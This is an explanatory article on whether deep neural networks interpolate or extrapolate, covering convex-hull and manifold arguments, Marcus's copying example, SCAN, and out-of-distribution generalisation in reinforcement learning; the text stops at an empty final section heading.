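# Whether deep networks interpolate or extrapolate, and what follows for reinforcement learning outside the training distribution

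## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learning agent

Interpolation is prediction between known data points, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) recounts how Kolmogorov and Wiener used the terms in the 1940s for signals that vary over time. Extrapolating meant forecasting a signal's future, and interpolating meant filling in a value between two observations. Machine learning researchers later adopted the terms to describe where a new input lies relative to a model's training examples. Deep neural networks, the models behind most current AI, predict well near those examples and often badly far from them. Researchers disagree about how to describe this behaviour and what would change it. The disagreement has practical consequences in reinforcement learning, where a program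 learns by acting and receiving rewards, because the program's actions can lead to situations that its training never covered.

### A network as a fitted curve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. Usually nobody can write down the function behind the examples, such as one that gives the right steering angle for every possible camera image. The network approximates that function, so it is called a function approximator.

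The plainest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, alternates multiplication by a matrix of weights with a simple nonlinear function. With one hidden layer it reads

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂. The nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

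If we train a small ReLU network on 50 points from the parabola y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the fitted function is made of straight segments that meet where hidden units switch on or off. Between −1 and 1, the examples keep the function close to the parabola, so at x = 0.35 the network predicts something near the true value of 0.12. Past x = 1, there are no examples to constrain it. If the last bend lies near the edge of the data, the function continues as a straight line with a slope of about 2 and reaches roughly 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Infinitely many other functions fit the same 50 points but give different values at x = 3. The prediction there therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one of these functions rather than another.

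The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from, here an even spread over the interval. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution, often from a region with no training data, as x = 3 does. But a batch of test points that all fall between 0.9 and 1 also comes from a different distribution, even though each point has training examples close by.

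### Four meanings of one word

Some theorists say that a model interpolates when it passes through every training point exactly, so that its training error is zero. This definition depends only on the fit, so a network that hits all 50 points of the parabola "interpolates" whether it is then queried at 0.35 or at 3. Balestriero and colleagues explicitly set this usage aside, and *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) warns against the same confusion, because a model that fits its training set perfectly can still receive inputs from outside it.

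A geometric definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, with non-negative weights that sum to one. On a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest point to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction counts as interpolation if the input lies in the hull or on its edge, whatever the model does with it. This definition can be lenient: if we remove the training points between −0.5 and 0.5 from the parabola example, x = 0 still counts as interpolation, although the nearest example is now half a unit away. With many input dimensions, the definition becomes very strict. Balestriero and colleagues argue that above about a hundred dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull.

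Researchers can also apply the same test inside the network. Each hidden layer turns the input into a list of numbers, which are coordinates in a latent space. Two photographs of a dog in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel and still be close together in a late layer. Researchers disagree about whether new inputs fall within the training hull in latent space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test samples do in the last hidden layer of typical networks, but also that measures of closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. The second finding fits the idea of local generalisation, in which accuracy falls as new inputs get further from the training examples.

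The fourth meaning is the usual one in reinforcement learning. An agent interpolates when the parameters of its environment, such as the strength of gravity, lie within the range used in training, and extrapolates otherwise.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives the current state, picks an action, and gets back a reward (a single number) and a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

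The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of taking action a in state s. A good policy looks further ahead than the next reward, since searching on a low battery may bring in a can now and a rescue later. What it should maximise is the expected return, the sum of future rewards

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sense of scale: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start. The value function gives, for each state, the return to expect from there under a given policy.

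The formal model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The can-collecting robot's whole policy would fit in a table with a few rows. A robot that steers by camera would need a row for every possible image, so engineers instead use a neural network for the policy, the value function or both. In terms of the fitted curve, the states the agent visited in training correspond to the points on the interval, and a state unlike any of them corresponds to a query at x = 3.

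### Families of environments

Testing an agent in the same fixed MDP it trained in gives little evidence about how it will handle new situations. To get that evidence, researchers need a family of environments and a way to specify which ones the agent trained on. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual MDP, which adds a context c to the ordinary MDP. The context is a set of parameters that stays constant during an episode (one run of the task) and may change between episodes. It can alter the transitions, the rewards, the starting states and what the agent observes. It might be the strength of gravity, the layout of a maze or the position of a goal. In the survey's medical example, each patient is a context, because patients respond differently to the same treatment.

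An experimenter then picks a set of contexts for training the agent and a set for testing it. The agent's score is its expected return on the test contexts. Zero-shot generalisation means performance in a new environment with no further training there. Kirk and colleagues also define a generalisation gap, the return on the training contexts minus the return on the test contexts. Readers need the test score as well as the gap, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

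How well an agent can perform depends heavily on whether it can observe the context. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 only if they differ. An agent that observes the context can earn the reward every time, while one that doesn't cannot tell which action is right, however much it trains. Biedenkapp also argues that treating the context as constant is too narrow, because some parameters, such as battery charge and joint wear, change as a result of the agent's actions.

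Contexts make "inside" and "outside" easy to define. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) keep the training and test contexts disjoint. They measure interpolation with test values inside the training limits and extrapolation with values outside them. Some experiments, such as those in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), fix three sets of contexts from the start, one for training and one for each kind of test.

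If friction and gravity vary independently between 0.5 and 1 in training, the training contexts fill a square, and a test context can lie inside it, outside it on one parameter, or outside it on both. Kirk and colleagues instead suppose that only one parameter varies at a time while the other stays at 1. The training contexts then form two lines that meet at a corner. This allows a new kind of test, which combines friction and gravity values that each appeared in training but never together.

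| Friction | Gravity | Relation to the training contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Inside: training covered this combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Each value is familiar, the combination is new |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Outside on friction, within the range on gravity |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Outside on both |

Kirk and colleagues call the second row combinatorial interpolation. They define it both as familiar values in unseen combinations and as a point inside the convex hull of the training contexts, but these definitions disagree. The hull of the two lines is a triangle that contains the point where friction and gravity are both 0.8 but excludes their own example, where both are 0.5. Only the first definition fits their examples. A context can be within range on every parameter and still lie outside the hull, so "within the training range" is a weaker claim than it seems.

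Other contexts, such as colour schemes, have no order. In Procgen, a widely used suite of video games, the context is a random seed from which the program builds a level. The standard test trains a policy on 200 seeds and then evaluates it on levels drawn from all seeds. Seed 150 is not between seeds 100 and 200 in any useful sense, so Procgen can measure how well a policy works on new levels, but not whether it interpolated or extrapolated. Among parameters that experimenters can set, Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered one to be easiest and extrapolation along an unordered one to be hardest.

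It also matters which part of the environment the context changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five sources of change: the starting states, the way states give rise to observations, the transitions, the rewards, and the machinery that carries out the policy (lower numerical precision on a robot's chip can alter its actions, for example). Robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to another, so a policy that copes with the changed observations under new lighting may still fail when ice changes the transitions.

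### How an agent's actions choose its inputs

Wibowo and colleagues use the term "distributional shift" only for changes in one of those five parts, not for changes in the data that result only from a change in policy. That rule is sensible for diagnosing an environment, but a network can receive an unfamiliar input in either case. Agents differ from classifiers here because their actions affect their later inputs. A driving agent that takes a wrong turn gets the view from the wrong road, while mislabeling a photograph doesn't change which one a classifier gets next.

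*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound in imitation learning, where training fits a policy to an expert's recorded actions. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, and errors don't affect later inputs, a run of T steps contains Tε errors on average. But an error at step t can lead the policy to a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then errs at all T − t remaining steps. Adding up ε(T − t) over the run gives about εT²/2. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the expected number of errors rises from 0.5 to about 12. The general bound is T²ε, and in some problems the number of errors does grow with the square of T.

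Continuous actions, such as motor torques, can make errors compound faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for smooth, deterministic policies, the error in use can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even in control systems that look harmless. The paper also shows that this compounding disappears if the expert's data have enough coverage, meaning that they represent enough of the situations the policy meets in use.

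These are worst cases, and compounding errors can matter less in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* why robots trained by imitation often do better when they carry out several planned actions before observing again. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave less room for errors to compound. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding errors affected this advantage much less than whether the demonstrator had relied on memory that the policy lacked. They trained their policies on 200 or more demonstrations per task, and compounding may well matter more where data are scarce.

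A reinforcement learning agent that gathers its own experience has some protection, because its training data include the states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues get a similar benefit in imitation learning by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches, which in many problems brings the growth in errors back to roughly linear. The protection is weaker when the agent learns from a fixed dataset, since the learned policy may favour actions that the dataset barely covers. It is also weaker when the context changes. A walking robot trained under one gravity and placed under another begins in a familiar posture and takes a familiar step, but the step lands differently and may leave the robot in a posture that never came up in training. A small extrapolation in gravity can therefore become a large extrapolation in state space within a few steps.

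## The view that deep networks interpolate and generalise only locally

A robot that lands in an unfamiliar posture still gets an action from its policy network, because a network returns an output for any input. Some researchers expect that action to be poor. They think more data or more weights enlarge the region where a network predicts well but don't change how it behaves outside that region. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, has argued for this view since 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related argument in the 1990s about rules that should hold for every input.

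### Interpolation on a manifold

A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Most points in that space look like static. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke width, and small changes of this kind can gradually turn one digit into another. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data in general lies on or near a manifold, a smooth, connected surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

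In the 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes deep learning as fitting a smooth map from this surface to the outputs, with each layer applying a simple continuous transformation. In *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017), he compared the whole process to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper. A new input that falls between training examples on the surface gets an output between theirs. This is interpolation in a learned latent space rather than between pixels. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher Manning's overview of one of the book's chapters, illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of two digit images usually doesn't produce a digit, but every point between them on the manifold is one.

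The account explains why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise when trained on real ones. Neighbouring points on the manifold mostly have similar real labels, so a network can infer the label of a new point from nearby training examples, which it can't do when the labels are random. But this works only if the training data densely cover every kind of variation that matters, which fits Bonnasse-Gahot's results on closeness to the training examples.

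Chollet calls the result local generalisation: a network handles new inputs if they differ from its training examples in ways that its designers anticipated and its data cover well, such as camera angle or lighting. Broad generalisation would mean handling unforeseen situations within one wide domain. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have this ability. Extreme generalisation means adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data, an ability he attributes to humans and other advanced animals.

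Chollet's main example is a Moon landing. A network that learned the launch parameters from examples, whether by supervised or reinforcement learning, would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches. Engineers need only a few, because the laws of physics also apply to launches that nobody has tried. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, since the engineers' physics is based on centuries of other people's observations. Still, it illustrates Chollet's view that networks lack a compact model that stays correct far from the data.

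Chollet explains the gap by distinguishing two kinds of abstraction: grouping things by similarity, as when someone sorts beetles into types, and finding exactly matching structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions do the same job and merges them. He thinks deep learning is good at the first and has almost no capacity for the second. In his example, a network needs a huge training set to sort lists of five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and must be completely retrained for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

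Chollet now applies his 2017 claim about local generalisation only to networks that do not adapt at test time, meaning that they neither search for a solution nor update their weights while working on a problem. He created ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that each have their own rule and only three or four examples. Between 2019 and 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, but the scores of base models on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at a cost of about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepts this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, and he credits test-time adaptation for it.

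One of his earlier predictions was too strong and has failed. The Keras Blog post listed tasks that deep learning could not learn from any amount of data, including writing a product's code from a manager's description. Language models now do this routinely. A defender of the view could reply, perhaps correctly, that their training data cover programming very densely, or that the models work in steps and test their code, which is closer to search than to a single pass through a smooth map.

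### Marcus's copying example

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers, using ten input units and ten output units, one for each digit, and ten hidden units. The network copied all 1,024 possible inputs correctly when trained on all of them, but when trained only on even numbers, it failed on odd ones. Given 1111111111, for example, it returned 1111111110. Varying the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples did not help.

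*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gives a four-digit version that is easier to follow. The training inputs are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and the correct output is always the same as the input. When then given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network generally answers 1110.

The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights. For a connection into an output unit, it changes the weight by

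Δw = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · a,

where η is the learning rate, t the target, o the unit's actual output (between 0 and 1) and a the activity of the unit at the other end of the connection. All even numbers end in 0, so the last output unit has t = 0 in every example. The error t − o is then always negative, and every update pushes the output towards 0. The formula has no term for the targets of the other output units, so their success at copying has no effect on the weights into this one. The last input unit has a related problem. Its activity is always 0, which makes every change to its outgoing weights 0 as well, so they keep their random starting values. The output units do share a hidden layer, but the network still has to learn the step from that layer to each output separately.

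The failure comes from how the numbers are encoded, not from their size. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8, which are both in the training set of even numbers, but in binary it is 0111, and every training example ends in 0. Marcus points out that the function "copy even numbers, subtract 1 from odd ones" fits all the training examples and gives 6 for an input of 7. Although 7 is an interpolation on the number line, it is an extrapolation in the network's input space because it lies outside the convex hull of the training points.

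Marcus uses a more lenient boundary than the hull. His "training space" contains every combination of feature values that individually appeared in training, so a network trained on 101 and 011 has 111 inside its training space, although 111 is outside the hull. A new pairing of familiar friction and gravity values would also count as inside. He leaves open how well networks perform within this space, but claims they cannot extend a rule such as "for every x, the output is x" to a feature value absent from training. The network has learned a separate mapping for each output digit, whereas a person who has grasped the rule can substitute anything for x.

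More experience does not necessarily help. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. The network still failed to reverse odd numbers, even though it had learned to output a final 1 when copying. By contrast, Marcus and colleagues found signs of rule learning in seven-month-old infants. After hearing sequences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li" for two minutes, the infants looked longer when they heard "wo fe fe" than when they heard "wo fe wo", although all these syllables were new to them.

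Marcus acknowledges that the argument has limits. The network's answer is a reasonable inference, since a final 1 never occurred in its training outputs. The argument also depends on how the network represents its input. A network that represents the whole number as the activity of a single unit, connected to the output with a weight of 1, copies every number correctly but can represent little else. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that the choice of input representation markedly affected how well networks extrapolated the copying function. So Marcus's result applies to networks that spread a variable over several units and train each connection independently, as most networks in cognitive science did at the time.

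### Early experiments and SCAN

Engineers had run into the problem before Marcus wrote about it. *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* (Barnard and Wessels, 1992) examined a report that multilayer perceptrons behaved strangely in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels attributed this to a mismatch between the technique and the task, and distinguished applications that need interpolation from those that need more. Haley and Soloway (1992) tested networks on four common functions and concluded that they could not extrapolate. In a 1997 experiment that Marcus cites, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel compared a network with human subjects on linear, exponential and quadratic functions. The people extended the functions beyond the trained range, but the network did not do so adequately.

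The best-known tests came two decades later. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands from 13 words, and the output uses six actions. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and ran each five times per experiment. They varied which commands the training set left out.

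| Test | Left out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

On random splits, networks trained on 4% of the commands reached about 93% accuracy on the rest. The length test required outputs longer than any in training, and the few successes were almost all at the shortest of the new lengths. Stopping too early was part of the problem, but even when Lake and Baroni forced the outputs to have the right length, the best network reached only 60.2% accuracy.

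The last two rows of the table describe similar tests, and the gap between their results supports Marcus's analysis. The training data included the action LTURN in longer sequences, because it is also part of the output for "walk left" and many other commands, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump" on its own. When Lake and Baroni added longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the rule would not need so many. The "turn left" test also produced odd errors. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

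### How later methods solved SCAN

Several methods now solve most or all of these tests, but ordinary training of a small network still doesn't. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) scored zero on the "jump" test in all four training conditions.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, solved SCAN without further training. With ordinary prompting, a version of GPT-3 got 16.7% on the length test. They then gave the model eight worked examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and 14 of how to translate the pieces, with each answer available for the next step. Accuracy rose to 99.7%. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) takes results like this as evidence that large language models can acquire compositional abilities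 from next-word prediction. That is a fair reading, but here people showed the model how to break up the commands. The 14 translation examples were meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), the grammar has only 20 rules. The method turns one long, unfamiliar problem into a series of short, familiar ones. Accuracy can still fall as problems get longer if the steps are error-prone. When Zhou and colleagues asked the model to join the last letters of a list of words, accuracy fell from 94% with four words to 74% with twelve.

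Another solution changes the training tasks. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of small tasks in which word meanings kept changing. Each task came with a few study examples, and the network had to use words in combinations that those examples did not show. After training, with its weights fixed, the network had an error rate below 1% on SCAN tests of the "jump" type. These tests cover new words and new word combinations but not new sentence structures. The training gives the network practice at using a word in a longer command after seeing it only on its own, so the "jump" test becomes an interpolation at the level of whole tasks.

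Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, tested how far the ability reaches. They retrained the 2023 transformer on its original task of inferring made-up grammars and got 95.2% on the standard benchmark. But 178 of the benchmark's 200 grammars combined types of rule in ways that also occurred in training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word commands to 64.5% on eight-word commands, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word commands. The network scored 0% on a type of rule left out of training, which returns one of its inputs. It also failed to chain two rules that it could apply separately. These results are close to what the local view predicts, and accuracy began to fall at command lengths well inside the training range.

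Other methods fit the same pattern. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), the MIRAGE system scored 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars. GECA, which creates extra training examples by recombining pieces of existing ones, reaches 82% on the "jump" test. But *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that it scores less than 52% on harder splits that maximise the difference between training and test combinations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), fine-tuning with reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the length test, but accuracy still fell as the outputs grew longer.

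Experiments with images suggest that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of visual features. Training on a wider range of combinations fixed this, but adding more images of the same combinations did not.

### What would count against the view

No result can count against the view if its defenders choose the measure of distance after seeing the result. They can say that the input was off the manifold when the network fails and on it when the network succeeds, because nobody can specify the manifold of English sentences or of a robot's possible postures. A fair test therefore has to name the measure in advance, such as output length, a feature value or an environment parameter like gravity.

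Once the measure of distance is fixed, the view predicts that accuracy falls as inputs get further from the training examples, and that adding examples mostly improves accuracy on inputs near them. Accuracy that stayed level far beyond the training limit would count against the view, provided the network had fixed weights and no outside help in breaking up the problem. Those conditions matter because Chollet already accepts that search and test-time training allow generalisation further from the training data. An ordinary network that learned to copy odd numbers after training only on even ones would refute Marcus's claim. A network whose designers had built in the same copying operation for every digit would not, because he recommends that kind of remedy.

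In a test of extrapolation, the correct answer also has to change beyond the limit. A network that always outputs zero extrapolates perfectly if zero is always right. Similarly, a walking policy may earn a high return under stronger gravity only because the old gait still works there. A better test would use a gravity at which the robot needs a different gait.

The view predicts high scores on new items from the training distribution, so such scores are not evidence against it. A large language model's success is hard to interpret as evidence for or against the view when nobody outside the company that trained it knows what the training data contained.

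Chollet also claims that scale cannot fix the problem. That claim needs a different test, in which researchers train larger and larger networks on the same data and measure their accuracy at a fixed distance from it. *COGITAO* (2025) did something similar with visual puzzles and found no significant improvement between one million and 25 million parameters. Those networks are tiny by current standards. If accuracy rose steadily at larger sizes, that would suggest that local generalisation is a matter of degree and not a fixed limit of curve fitting.

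## The view that every prediction in high dimensions is an extrapolation

The convex hull of the training data is an obvious boundary to fix in advance when testing local generalisation, because geometry alone determines whether a point lies inside it. Balestriero and colleagues applied this test in 2021 and concluded that new inputs with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside. By that standard, image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time, and since some of them outperform people, extrapolation can't be why networks fail. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk summarised LeCun's position as the view that it is specious to call neural networks interpolators, because everything in high dimensions is extrapolation.

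### Why new points fall outside the hull

A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if it is further out in some direction than every training point. In high dimensions, a new point is usually further out than every training point in its own direction from the centre. Suppose we pick points uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional ball. A typical point is about 99% of the way from the centre to the surface. But the directions from the centre to two such points are almost at right angles, so a typical training point reaches only about 10% of the way to the surface in the new point's direction. It would take an enormous number of training points for any of them to reach as far in that direction as the new point does.

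Balestriero and colleagues make the argument precise with a theorem they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As they state it, the probability that a new point from a d-dimensional ball lies in the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 as d grows if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. This threshold is about 51 points in 20 dimensions and about 10¹³ in 100 dimensions. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has only about a million training images, roughly a ten-millionth of the 100-dimensional threshold.

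The half of this statement that Balestriero and colleagues need is correct, but the other half is not. Bárány and Füredi studied whether every point in a sample is a corner of the sample's hull, meaning that none lies inside the hull of the rest. With fewer points than their threshold, this is almost certain, so a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull. Above the threshold, at least one point probably lies inside the hull of the rest, but any particular new point may still be very unlikely to. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) gives the threshold for a single new point, which Pivovarov proved in 2007, as roughly d^(d/2). This is far higher than the figure Balestriero and colleagues use, so the correction strengthens their case. The paper also gives the threshold for a cube, about 2.14^d.

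| Dimensions | Ball, 2^(d/2)/d | Ball, d^(d/2) | Cube, 2.14^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 10¹³ | 4 million |
| 100 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10³³ |

All three formulas describe the limit of infinitely many dimensions, so the values for 20 dimensions are only rough estimates.

Being in the hull is also a much stricter condition than being within the training range on every coordinate. With 1,000 training points from a 100-dimensional cube, a new point is within all the ranges about 82% of the time, but it is almost never in the hull.

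### Why a low-dimensional manifold does not help

On Chollet's account, a new image might well fall between the training images on their low-dimensional manifold. Balestriero and colleagues reply that whether the image lies inside the training images' hull in pixel space depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data, not on the dimension of the manifold.

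A circle is one-dimensional, since a single angle locates any point on it, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane. However many training points we place on the circle, their hull is a polygon whose edges cut across the inside of the circle. A new point on the circle always falls outside this polygon, even if there are training points very close to it on both sides. If the data lay on a straight line instead, a new point between two training points would be inside the hull.

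A set of images can span hundreds of dimensions even when a few numbers are enough to describe each one. In a black 28 × 28 image with one white pixel, two numbers give the pixel's position, but the 784 possible images span 783 dimensions, and none of them is a weighted average of the others. Averaging an image with the white pixel in column 10 and one with it in column 12 of the same row produces two grey pixels, not a white pixel in column 11.

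Balestriero and colleagues confirmed the point with simulations. When the data lay on a one-dimensional path that turned through every dimension of the space, the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the convex hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the number of training points needed.

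### Measurements on images

Balestriero and colleagues then counted how many test images lie in the hull of the training images for ImageNet and two smaller datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). In pixel space, they used either a patch from the centre of each image or a blurred and shrunken copy, with up to 147 dimensions. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they added dimensions and became negligible long before the full number of pixels.

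They also looked for interpolation in latent space. ResNet18, a widely used image network, turns each image into 512 numbers before assigning a label. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted again, for a network trained on ImageNet and for one with random weights.

| Dataset | ResNet18 | Inside hull, 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
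| MNIST | Untrained | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Trained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Untrained | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Trained | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | Untrained | 91% | 30% | 3% |

Leaving out coordinates can move a point into the hull but not out of it, so the share of images inside can't be higher with all 512 numbers than with 30. Training the network made little difference on CIFAR and ImageNet. The share fell less steeply when random linear combinations of the pixels were used in place of ResNet18, with 15% of CIFAR test images and 22% of ImageNet ones still inside at 30 dimensions.

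Two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data can hide whether a point lies in the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to map the corners of an eight-dimensional hypercube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. The maps made many corners look like interior points.

An image can be outside the hull but close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10 lies outside the training hull in pixel space. The distance from a test image to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averages 10%.

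### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Bonnasse-Gahot accepted these facts about high dimensions in 2022 but disputed the choice of coordinates. He argued that if a hidden layer's activities lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions, researchers should look for the hull in coordinates that run along that surface.

He illustrates this with two neurons that respond to a position on a line. Each neuron has a preferred position and responds less the further away the stimulus is. Suppose, for example, that the neurons prefer −1 and 1, and their responses are exp(−(x + 1)²) and exp(−(x − 1)²). If the training points are x = −1 and x = 1, a test point at x = 0 is between them. The two responses are about (1, 0.02) and (0.02, 1) at the training points and (0.37, 0.37) at the test point. The hull of the training responses is the straight line segment between them, which passes through (0.51, 0.51),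 so the test response is outside it. The same test point is inside the hull when we measure position but outside it when we measure neural activity, because the responses follow a curve.

To find such coordinates in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then froze each network and trained a second network, an autoencoder, to reconstruct the activities of those units after passing them through a narrow layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He fed the reconstructed activities to the original network's output layer and measured how much accuracy remained. On artificial data of known dimension, the method recovered that dimension.

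The networks needed four to eight numbers to keep their accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. In so few dimensions, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

With 16 latent dimensions only about half did, which let him check whether hull membership predicts correct answers. He fitted a statistical model that predicted correctness from both hull membership and distance to the nearest training example. Distance was the main predictor, while the effect of hull membership varied across datasets and networks. The networks were more likely to mislabel images that were inside the hull but far from any training example, and they usually labeled images just outside the hull correctly. The perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 did not fit this pattern for some distance measures, but those networks performed poorly anyway.

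### What each side has shown

Both sets of results can be true, because a curved change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the hull. Balestriero and colleagues showed that hull membership in pixels or raw hidden activities is useless for predicting errors. If nearly every test image is outside the hull and a good network labels most of them correctly, being outside can't be what causes its mistakes. They did not measure whether accuracy falls with distance from the training data, so their results do not count against local generalisation. They remark that extrapolation is not necessarily something to avoid, which is fair for the kind they measured, but that kind includes images very similar to the training data.

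Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about distance is more informative than his count of points inside the hull. With tens of thousands of training images and eight dimensions or fewer, most test images from the same distribution would fall inside the hull almost regardless of what the network had learned. Balestriero and colleagues found around 90% inside with ten dimensions, even for an untrained network. The low number of latent dimensions may also partly reflect the task. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, and a classifier can discard nearly everything that doesn't help tell them apart. A network that predicts the next word of a text or the torques for a robot's joints may need to keep far more, and then few test points would fall inside the hull.

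Neither side tested inputs from outside the training distribution, since each dataset's test images came from the same source as its training images. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a network would control a robot in a posture not seen in training.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, considers the dispute as a philosopher and concludes that both accounts are probably right. Most predictions are close to interpolation on the manifold and are also extrapolation by the hull test. That seems correct for the image classifiers in these experiments. Freeborn also thinks networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold. This claim matters more for agents, and the hull experiments are not evidence for or against it.

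### Which measure of distance predicts error

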